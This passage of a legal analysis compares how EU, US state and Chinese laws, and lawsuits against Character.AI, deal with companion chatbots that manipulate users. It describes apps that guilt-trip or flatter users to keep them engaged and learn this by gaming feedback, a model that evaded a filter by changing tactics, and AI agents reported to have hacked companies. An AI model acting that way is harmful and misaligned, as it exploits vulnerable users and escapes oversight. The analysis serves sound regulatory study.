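Point (a) of article 5(1) concerns manipulative techniques. It applies only if four conditions are met:

1. A company markets the system in the EU, supplies it for first use there, or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
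4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision, and from the decision to the harm.

Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system exploits that vulnerability, and the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply. But it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may be less able to make one.

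The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain them at length, but the guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the terms are interpreted.

Point (a) originally covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without these additions, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, because users can read everything a chatbot writes to them.

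The European Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A technique can qualify even if people notice the influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. This is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition, under which an open guilt trip is only a failed attempt at manipulation.

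The Commission interprets Article 5 as covering manipulation that no human intended, even though the article uses the word "purposefully". Citing Carroll and colleagues' paper, it says that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, and it adds that a system can also learn this by gaming human feedback. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against harm.

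Japan's clause on manipulation leaves this question open, so the Commission's answer is an advantage for users. But a court may reject it. A company could argue that the Commission has made the word "purposefully" almost meaningless, and could quote the Commission's own view that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

### Persuasion, and manipulation that stays legal

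Article 5 doesn't affect lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a system persuades if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent and compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also count in a company's favour.

By this test, the gym's chatbot manipulates its customer when it exploits her shame. But the manipulation doesn't breach article 5 either, because a month's fee is not significant harm.

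The harm condition also permits some manipulation that serves a good purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the health benefit outweighs it, so the system isn't likely to cause significant harm. Japan's clause is stricter on this point.

Article 5 is harder to apply to political manipulation. The Commission lists four main types of harm, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and wider harm to society can add to them. Someone who votes differently because a chatbot gave her false figures has suffered none of the four. Article 5 would therefore probably not cover most of the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, however inaccurate the chatbot's claims.

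Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even without manipulation or harm. The Commission points out that an employer who uses a system this way breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids such use. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover software that infers from an employee's messages that she is miserable, or a companion app that people use at home.

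### Applying the ban to a companion app

The companion app that learned to use guilt on the susceptible 2% of its users easily meets the first condition. The Act applies to an American company that offers its app in the EU. It exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but that exemption doesn't cover a company that compares two versions of a released app on its customers.

The technique probably qualifies too, and "purposefully manipulative" fits it best. If the app responds with guilt whenever a susceptible user says good night, the company can hardly call this incidental. A guilt trip isn't subliminal, because the user reads it. It could be deceptive, since a message saying the software will be lonely is false, but the user knows she is talking to software. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to make this clear where it isn't obvious, and has applied since August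 2026, as Fadilpašić reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026).

Whether the app materially distorts behaviour depends on whose behaviour the authority examines. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 users stayed 29 minutes longer because of the guilt trip. Averaged over all 1,000, that is 35 seconds, which sounds like the minor influence that the European Commission excludes. But each of the 20 would lose about 176 hours a year if this happened every night. The Commission starts with the average member of the group that a system targets, but lets authorities consider specific individuals where the manipulation is personalised. An authority should therefore examine the effect on the 20 users who stayed longer.

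It would also have to show that guilt appreciably impaired their ability to decide. The company could point to the farewell experiment, in which many people stayed out of politeness even though they knew they had meant to leave.

The case is weakest on significant harm and its cause. The Commission's guidelines give two examples of companion apps. An app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, could fall under the ban. An app with a human-like design that keeps people more engaged is legal if it involves no other manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The app that uses guilt lies somewhere between these examples. An authority would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm accumulates or can be reversed. Months of lost sleep and cancelled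 evenings with friends might be enough, but this is uncertain.

The company would also argue that its users were already lonely. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a person's private life that lead to depression. The British trial on attachment and the French trial on loneliness provide only partial evidence against this argument, because neither isolated the effect of guilt trips at the end of a conversation.

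Unlike an individual claimant, an authority only has to show that significant harm is reasonably likely, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what the app did to one person. Each new study of companion chatbots also makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The case would be much stronger if the user were 14. The Commission's examples under point (b) include a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. A lonely adult can't rely on point (b), because the Commission does not regard loneliness, which anyone can experience, as a specific social or economic situation. She would have to rely on point (a) and show that the app impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

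### Fines and complaints without compensation

National market surveillance authorities enforce article 5 through the system that member states use to remove unsafe products from sale. They can order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system, and can fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. The maximum fine is therefore €700,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million, and €700 million for a large company with a turnover of €10 billion.

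Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a researcher who has audited an app's goodbye messages could send in the results. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, the company's records or any part of a fine.

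No authority appears to have announced an investigation or a decision on manipulation under article 5. The Act's first enforcement test came in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and concerned hacking rather than manipulation. The EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Chatbot companies may feel more pressure from other laws. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services with stricter duties under the Digital Services Act, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports.

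The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but it leaves other liability laws in place. In Germany, for instance, people can claim damages from someone who breaks a statute meant to protect individuals. A user could argue that article 5 is such a statute, though no known judgment has decided this.

### Consumer law for smaller harms

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or treating them aggressively. The European Commission points out that it has no threshold of significant harm. A practice is unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase or contract that she would not otherwise have taken, and nobody has to prove that it did.

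This law suits the gym's customer better than article 5. Everything the chatbot told her was true, but under the directive accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts her decision. A practice is also more likely to count as aggressive if the business sets disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, or knowingly exploits a circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. The gym might reply that its software detected her shame but no staff knew about it, and that the average consumer would have cancelled anyway. The second argument has been weaker since *Compass Banca* (2024), in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

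Consumer law can apply when a user stays in a companion app for another half-hour, even though she isn't buying anything. The law is now usually interpreted to cover a decision to continue using a service, and the Commission has proposed writing this into legislation, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026).

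Since 2022, EU countries have had to let consumers harmed by unfair practices claim compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Each country sets the detailed conditions. Consumers can therefore realistically seek a refund, but they are much less likely to be compensated for lost friendships.

Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, approved consumer organisations can sue companies over practices that harm consumers collectively. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act. To get a court order stopping a practice, an organisation doesn't have to prove that any individual suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. Once it has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain, it can ask the court to make the company disclose more, such as its comparisons of different goodbye messages.

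Compensation is harder to get this way. The directive provides a procedure but no new right to damages, so the organisation still has to base its claim on another law. Some countries also require each consumer to sign up, which people won't do if they don't know that an app manipulated them.

### Product liability for psychological harm

People with serious psychological harm may soon have a better claim. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Unlike Japan's Product Liability Act, it covers software, including AI systems, and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user could claim compensation for diagnosed depression caused by an app, but not for losing sleep and friends without becoming ill.

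The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so a company would gain little by arguing that its model learned to guilt-trip users without being designed to. A stronger argument would be that a chatbot that guilt-trips users is annoying but not unsafe. No court has yet had to decide that question under the new rules.

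The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may then rebut the presumption. For a user who can't see the company's test records, these rules may matter more than the fact that the directive covers software.

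Apps already on the market will probably stay under the old rules until the company changes them substantially, for example through a major update. Whether software counted as a product under those rules was disputed.

National law still governs harm outside this directive, such as distress without a diagnosis or purely financial loss, and claimants usually have to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have given manipulated users only limited help, because its rules on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk AI systems, and most companion apps would probably not have counted as high-risk.

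### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission announced a broader reform of consumer law in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). Its proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

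Article 10 of the draft would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Similar wording in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, whereas the new ban would cover every business with an online interface, including a gym. The draft also covers how a business operates its interface, which seems wide enough to include a chatbot's automatic reply to "goodbye", although a company might object that the chatbot's message is not part of the interface.

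The draft might also protect lonely adults better than the AI Act does. As the blog explains, its description of vulnerable consumers includes people in any specific circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. Severe loneliness could qualify. In cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the draft Digital Fairness Act and a separate draft on children are the first proposed EU laws to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) criticises the draft as too lenient on such features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal,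 2026) welcomes parts of it but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. An off switch seems a weak protection against guilt trips by chatbots, because the people who most need it may worry about hurting the chatbot's feelings.

Others doubt that the EU needs another law. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an argument that existing legislation already partly covers many of these practices. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission blames both insufficient enforcement and legal uncertainty. A new prohibition wouldn't fix enforcement by itself, but a regulation would let the Commission enforce the rules directly, which it can't do under the present directive.

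### Is the ban too narrow or too vague?

Zhong (2024), in *Regulating AI*, notes complaints that article 5 protects people too little and proposes revisions. For example, a company can deliberately use a companion app to make thousands of people feel guilty every night without breaking article 5, as long as no one is likely to suffer significant harm. Yet small harms to many people may add up to a large one. Psychological harm also builds up slowly and is hard to measure, so the significant harm threshold favours companies in the cases where companion chatbots are most likely to do damage.

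Defenders can reply that article 5 is a complete ban with the Act's highest fines, so lawmakers should reserve it for the worst cases. A ban on all manipulative AI might prohibit a cafeteria app that lists salads first. Consumer law deals with lesser manipulation, and the Commission sees it as complementary to article 5. This reply works for the gym's customer, who mainly wants her money back, but less well for the adult who has lost sleep and friends. Consumer law was written for economic decisions, and her harm may be too slight for article 5 and not medical enough for product liability.

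The opposite complaint is that companies can't tell what the ban covers. The Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" or "significant harm". Zhong's paper proposes definitions of the first three and identifies three subliminal and five manipulative techniques. A developer who wants to build a warm, engaging AI companion has to guess whether it will be treated like the Commission's example of a legal companion or its example of a prohibited one, and could be fined up to 7% of turnover for guessing wrong.

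A precise list of forbidden tactics would be easier to follow but also easier to evade, much as Williams and colleagues' model got round a filter by changing tactics. Courts have also applied broad terms such as "unfair" and "negligent" for decades and clarified them case by case. But there are no such cases yet on manipulation under article 5. Until an authority decides some, companies won't know exactly what the article bans, and users won't know whether it protects them.

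A decision on a companion app would help both, even if the company won. The authority would have to say how much lost sleep or isolation counts as significant harm, and what evidence can link that harm to a chatbot's replies.

| Question | AI Act, article 5 | Consumer law | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Consumers; approved consumer organisations | People who have suffered the damage |
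| To whom? | The national market surveillance authority | National consumer authorities and courts | National courts |
| What must they prove? | Only grounds for suspicion; the authority must then establish the technique, the distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | A practice likely to distort the average consumer's decision; for compensation, also a loss that it caused | A defect, damage such as a diagnosed psychological illness, and a causal link, sometimes with the help of a presumption |
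| What can the body order? | Correction or withdrawal of the system, and a fine; no compensation | An order to stop, a fine, compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract | Compensation |
| What have complainants obtained? | No known decision on manipulation | No known result on manipulation by a chatbot | Nothing, as it covers only products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

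## Laws written for companion chatbots

Under the EU's ban, an authority has to decide case by case whether a companion app causes significant harm. Several American states and China have instead passed laws specifically on companion chatbots, which list duties for the companies that run them. Some duties concern information, such as telling users that the chatbot is an AI system, and others concern conduct, such as not using guilt to keep a user from leaving. The two American laws passed in 2025 contain almost no rules on manipulative conduct. Washington, Oregon and China adopted such rules in 2026, though Washington's and Oregon's protect only minors.

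### California's and New York's duties to inform

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

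As passed, SB 243 requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled;
- warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI system, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content;
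- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.

None of this stops a chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving. One earlier version of the bill required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use (BillTrack50, *CA SB243*, 2025), and another required an outside audit with a public summary (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 243*). The final text contains neither requirement. The annual reports won't reveal much about manipulation either. Even the number of referrals is ambiguous, since a high figure could mean many distressed users or a sensitive detector.

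California strengthened its chatbot rules for minors in September 2026 with SB 1119. The law sets time limits and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It also requires a self-harm protocol, but its notices go to all users. At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice is required only once a day. The text is in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

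An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would also have required the notice to say that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". That wording would have been more useful to someone whose AI companion claims to be hurt, because it directly contradicts the claim.

### Oregon's and Washington's bans on guilt trips

Oregon and Washington passed their companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls them a next generation of rules that also cover engagement optimisation and design.

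Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to describing the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It applies when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to "arouse guilt or sympathy". They must also prevent rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion.

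The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prohibit. They include guilt-tripping, praising excessively, imitating romance, encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

Oregon's rule on guilt trips deals well with unintended manipulation, because a company must take reasonable measures to prevent guilt trips even if it never chose them as a tactic. But Oregon's rule on rewards depends on their purpose, and several of Washington's eight techniques cover only praise or statements "designed" to have a particular effect. If a model learned from users' ratings to flatter teenagers, its operator could argue that nobody designed the praise.

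Lists of tactics also leave gaps. The most effective tactic in the farewell experiment was hinting that the companion had one more thing to say. Oregon's wording would probably miss this tactic because it works through curiosity. Washington's might cover it as a statement designed to discourage taking breaks, but only if someone designed it for that purpose.

### China's rules on dependence and exit

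The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures jointly with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that offer the public sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

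A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains these rules on manipulation and dependence:

- Article 8 prohibits excessive pandering that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It also prohibits using psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.
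- Under article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- Article 14 prohibits virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Other companion services need a guardian's consent for children under 14, and providers must offer a mode for minors with settings such as time limits.
- Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, to repeat this prominently if a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
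- Under article 19, leaving must be easy. When a user asks to leave, for example by closing a window or entering a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

Article 19 is the best rule in any of these laws for stopping chatbots from manipulating users who try to leave. It prohibits a chatbot from continuing the conversation after the user asks to leave, whatever emotion the chatbot appeals to, so it covers hints as well as guilt trips. It also protects adults. But it is unclear whether typing "good night" counts as asking to leave, or whether the user has to use a set command.

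Article 8 is harder to apply because, to find manipulation, an authority has to decide that a user's decision was unreasonable and that it harmed her rights or interests. Article 10 may be easier to enforce against a company whose documents show that it trained its model to maximise conversation time, since the authority could argue that users' dependence was a goal.

The table leaves out self-harm, which all five laws address.

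| Law | Duties to inform | Rules against manipulative conduct | Whom those rules protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 as passed | Notice if users might be misled; break reminders every three hours for known minors | None | Nobody |
| New York | Notice to all users at the start and every three hours | None | Nobody |
| Oregon | Notice if users might be misled; break reminders every three hours for minors | No guilt trips at exit, rewards to maximise use, or false claims about the companion itself | Minors |
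| Washington | Notice to all users at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Eight prohibited techniques | Minors |
| China | Notice to all users; time reminders every two hours; warnings on signs of dependence | No manipulation, induced dependence or obstruction of exit | Everyone |

### Do notices and reminders change anything?

A notice can help people who don't realize they are talking to a chatbot, but users of companion apps usually do. The experiments on flattery and farewells suggest that a chatbot can influence people even when they know what it is.

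Notices may even do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding isolated people that their companion isn't human could make them feel more alone. This risk is plausible, but no published trial appears to have tested the notices these laws require.

Reminders about time address a different problem, but one every three hours is too infrequent for many harmful conversations. In the earlier example, guilt kept susceptible users in a companion app for an extra 29 minutes at bedtime. Someone who had already chatted for an hour would still go to sleep without seeing a reminder.

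Evidence from other products is discouraging. Internal TikTok documents, released in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky, showed that a prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Strict limits may not work either. After China restricted minors' online gaming in 2019, David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined. However, their data didn't separate minors from adults, so they could have missed an effect on minors.

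Rules on conduct are easier to check. Researchers could pose as teenagers in Oregon and in states without a similar law, say goodbye to the same apps before and after January 2027, and count how often the apps try to make them feel guilty for leaving. A fall in Oregon but not in the other states would be good evidence that the rule had worked.

### Who can sue, and for how much

SB 243 gives users a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a public authority to act. Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can ask for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps because harms such as lost sleep and distress are hard to value in money.

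Suppose an operator knows that a user is 14 and fails to show him a break reminder on 40 long evenings. If each omission is a violation, the user could claim at least $40,000. But he would have to show that the missing reminders injured him, and the operator could weaken his claim by citing evidence that such reminders hardly change behaviour.

Oregon offers the same $1,000 for violations of its conduct rules, which is more useful because a guilt trip can itself cause the harm. It is less clear how courts would count violations, because the duty is to take reasonable measures and an operator could argue that 40 guilt trips show one failure to take them.

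Washington, the state with the longest list of forbidden techniques, treats a breach as an unfair practice under its consumer protection act. Users can sue, but the law sets no fixed sum for damages, according to LexBlog. The act compensates only injury to business or property, and Washington's courts have held that this excludes personal injury. A teenager who bought gifts to keep an AI companion could therefore recover the money, but probably nothing for months of isolation.

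In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general can ask a court to order that violations stop and to impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The earlier bill, A. 6767, would have let people sue if they had physically injured themselves because of a violation.

China's Measures do not give users a right to compensation, so users would have to seek it under other laws. But article 21 requires every provider to have an easy-to-use complaints channel with set steps and deadlines, and to tell complainants the result.

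Chinese authorities can order corrections, suspend new registrations or close a service. Where other laws set no penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harmed someone's life or health. New York's maximum daily penalty adds up to the same amount in two days, so companies in China have more reason to fear closure than a fine.

Some businesses object to private lawsuits. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that the Washington Liability Reform Coalition argued that letting such suits define the standards would create uncertainty for companies that comply in good faith. Guidance from a regulator could reduce that uncertainty. But if only a regulator can sue, a user whose case the regulator doesn't take up has no remedy.

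### Free speech and federal attempts to override state law

Operators can argue that a rule about what a chatbot writes restricts speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far states can do that. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence of harm was weak. A ban on arousing "sympathy" could be vulnerable for similar reasons, since it depends on the content of a message. Notice requirements are safer, because courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. The duties most likely to survive a challenge may therefore have the least effect.

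The states can reasonably reply that Oregon's rule on guilt trips applies only after a minor has tried to leave, so it regulates how a business treats a customer and doesn't keep ideas from anyone. A chatbot's claim to be lonely is also false. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that it is.

That year, the federal appeals court for the western states also let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds for minors, but blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts. The case concerned how platforms select posts, so it doesn't settle whether a state can forbid particular chatbot replies.

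The federal government may also try to override state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order lacks the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the companion chatbot laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

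Supporters of a single federal standard say companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. The companion laws already differ on definitions, age rules and the timing of notices. But a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, and an hourly reminder is not expensive. The executive order also told officials drafting a federal law not to propose overriding state child-safety protections. This exception helps the bans in Oregon and Washington more than New York's notices, which are for users of all ages.

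No court challenge to any of these companion laws appears to have been reported.

### Should the law protect adults from their AI companions?

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares American and Chinese rules, concludes that American law lets adults decide how close they get to an AI companion and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and also tried to protect their real relationships.

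There is a good case for letting adults use AI companions as they choose. Some people find them comforting, and an official who calls their attachment excessive is judging how they should live. The risk of official interference is greater in China because article 8 also bans content that violates "core socialist values". The same authorities can therefore police both psychological manipulation and political opinion, although freedom of thought is meant to protect people from governments too.

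The charge of paternalism doesn't apply equally to every rule. A rule against obstructing users who try to leave protects a decision they have already made, so American states could extend it to adults without judging whether their relationships with chatbots are healthy. At present, the bans in Oregon and Washington don't protect adults, even those whom an app has isolated for months.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) instead proposes adding mental state to the criteria for vulnerable users. This would help lonely adults, whom age-based rules miss. However, a company would have to infer which users are fragile to protect them, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can use signs of fragility to target people.

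### Which chatbots escape the definitions

Many people confide in general-purpose assistants that no company markets as companions. SB 243's definition depends on what a system can do, so ChatGPT might qualify, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says the status of such products remains uncertain. The definitions in New York and Oregon are easier to avoid because they cover only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions *and* sustain a personal dialogue. A company could avoid them by removing the unprompted questions, even if its chatbot still guilt-tripped users.

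China narrowed its definition during drafting. The December draft covered any "emotional interaction", according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), but the final text covers only sustained emotional interaction. Work assistants and customer service bots are exempt only if they don't offer such interaction, so an assistant that someone regularly confides in might still be covered.

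Others complain that the definitions are too broad. IAPP's *A view from DC* argues that Washington's law will apply to ordinary business chatbots as they become more conversational. California exempts the gym's chatbot if the gym uses it only for customer service. Washington's exemption may not apply if a bot sustains a relationship and provokes emotional responses, and the gym's bot remembers a customer's goals and exploits her shame. Even if Washington's law applied, an adult customer would get only a notice that she is talking to an AI system.

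Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the conduct of all consumer chatbots. For example, a rule against obstructing users who want to leave or cancel doesn't need a definition of companionship.

| Question | California, SB 243 | New York | Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Anyone injured by a violation | Users can report a breach, but only the attorney general can sue | Injured users; in Washington, also the attorney general | Users and the public |
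| To whom? | The courts | The attorney general, who can go to court | The courts | The provider; the Cyberspace Administration and other authorities supervise it |
| What must they prove? | A breach of a listed duty and an injury it caused | For the attorney general, a missing notice or protocol | A breach and a resulting injury; in Washington, to business or property | No set standard for complaints; the authority must establish a breach |
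| What can the body order? | An order to stop, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation | An order to stop, penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and other remedies the court thinks fit | An order to stop and damages; in Oregon, at least $1,000 per violation | Correction, suspension or closure, and fines; no compensation under the Measures |
| What have complainants obtained? | No known judgment | No known penalty | Nothing, as the laws are not yet in force | No known decision on manipulation |

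## Lawsuits by families against Character.AI and OpenAI

The first families who sued chatbot companies over a child's death or injury relied on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, because the companion chatbot laws came too late for them to use. Several families have settled, but no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's injury.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

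In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

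Garcia alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, and that its characters stuttered, said "uhm" and insisted they were real people. Some posed as licensed therapists. According to her complaint, Sewell became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one character. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that chatbots had manipulated her son and that the company had designed them "to gain trust, and to keep children like him endlessly engaged".

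No court has tested these allegations at a trial. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In her order of 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the other claims proceed, including product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

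Conway also found that the company could owe its users a duty of care, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. It could owe this duty even though it did not have custody of Sewell in the way a hospital has custody of a patient.

### Is a chatbot app a product?

Strict product liability doesn't require proof of fault, but it applies only to products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected claims that a violent video game was a defective product because it inspired a killing.

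Conway held that the app is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She cited a Florida decision that had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone. The missing age checks, the human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content were matters of design, while what the characters said about sex and suicide was content.

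This distinction could help people who complain of manipulation. Rewarding a model for long conversations is a design choice, so a claimant can challenge that training instead of the guilt trip it produced. But the distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because even a mannerism such as "uhm" consists of words. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. On that reasoning, a claimant could trace almost any reply to the design, and another court might find that too generous to claimants.

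### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech, because the defendants had compared chatbots with video game characters without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model.

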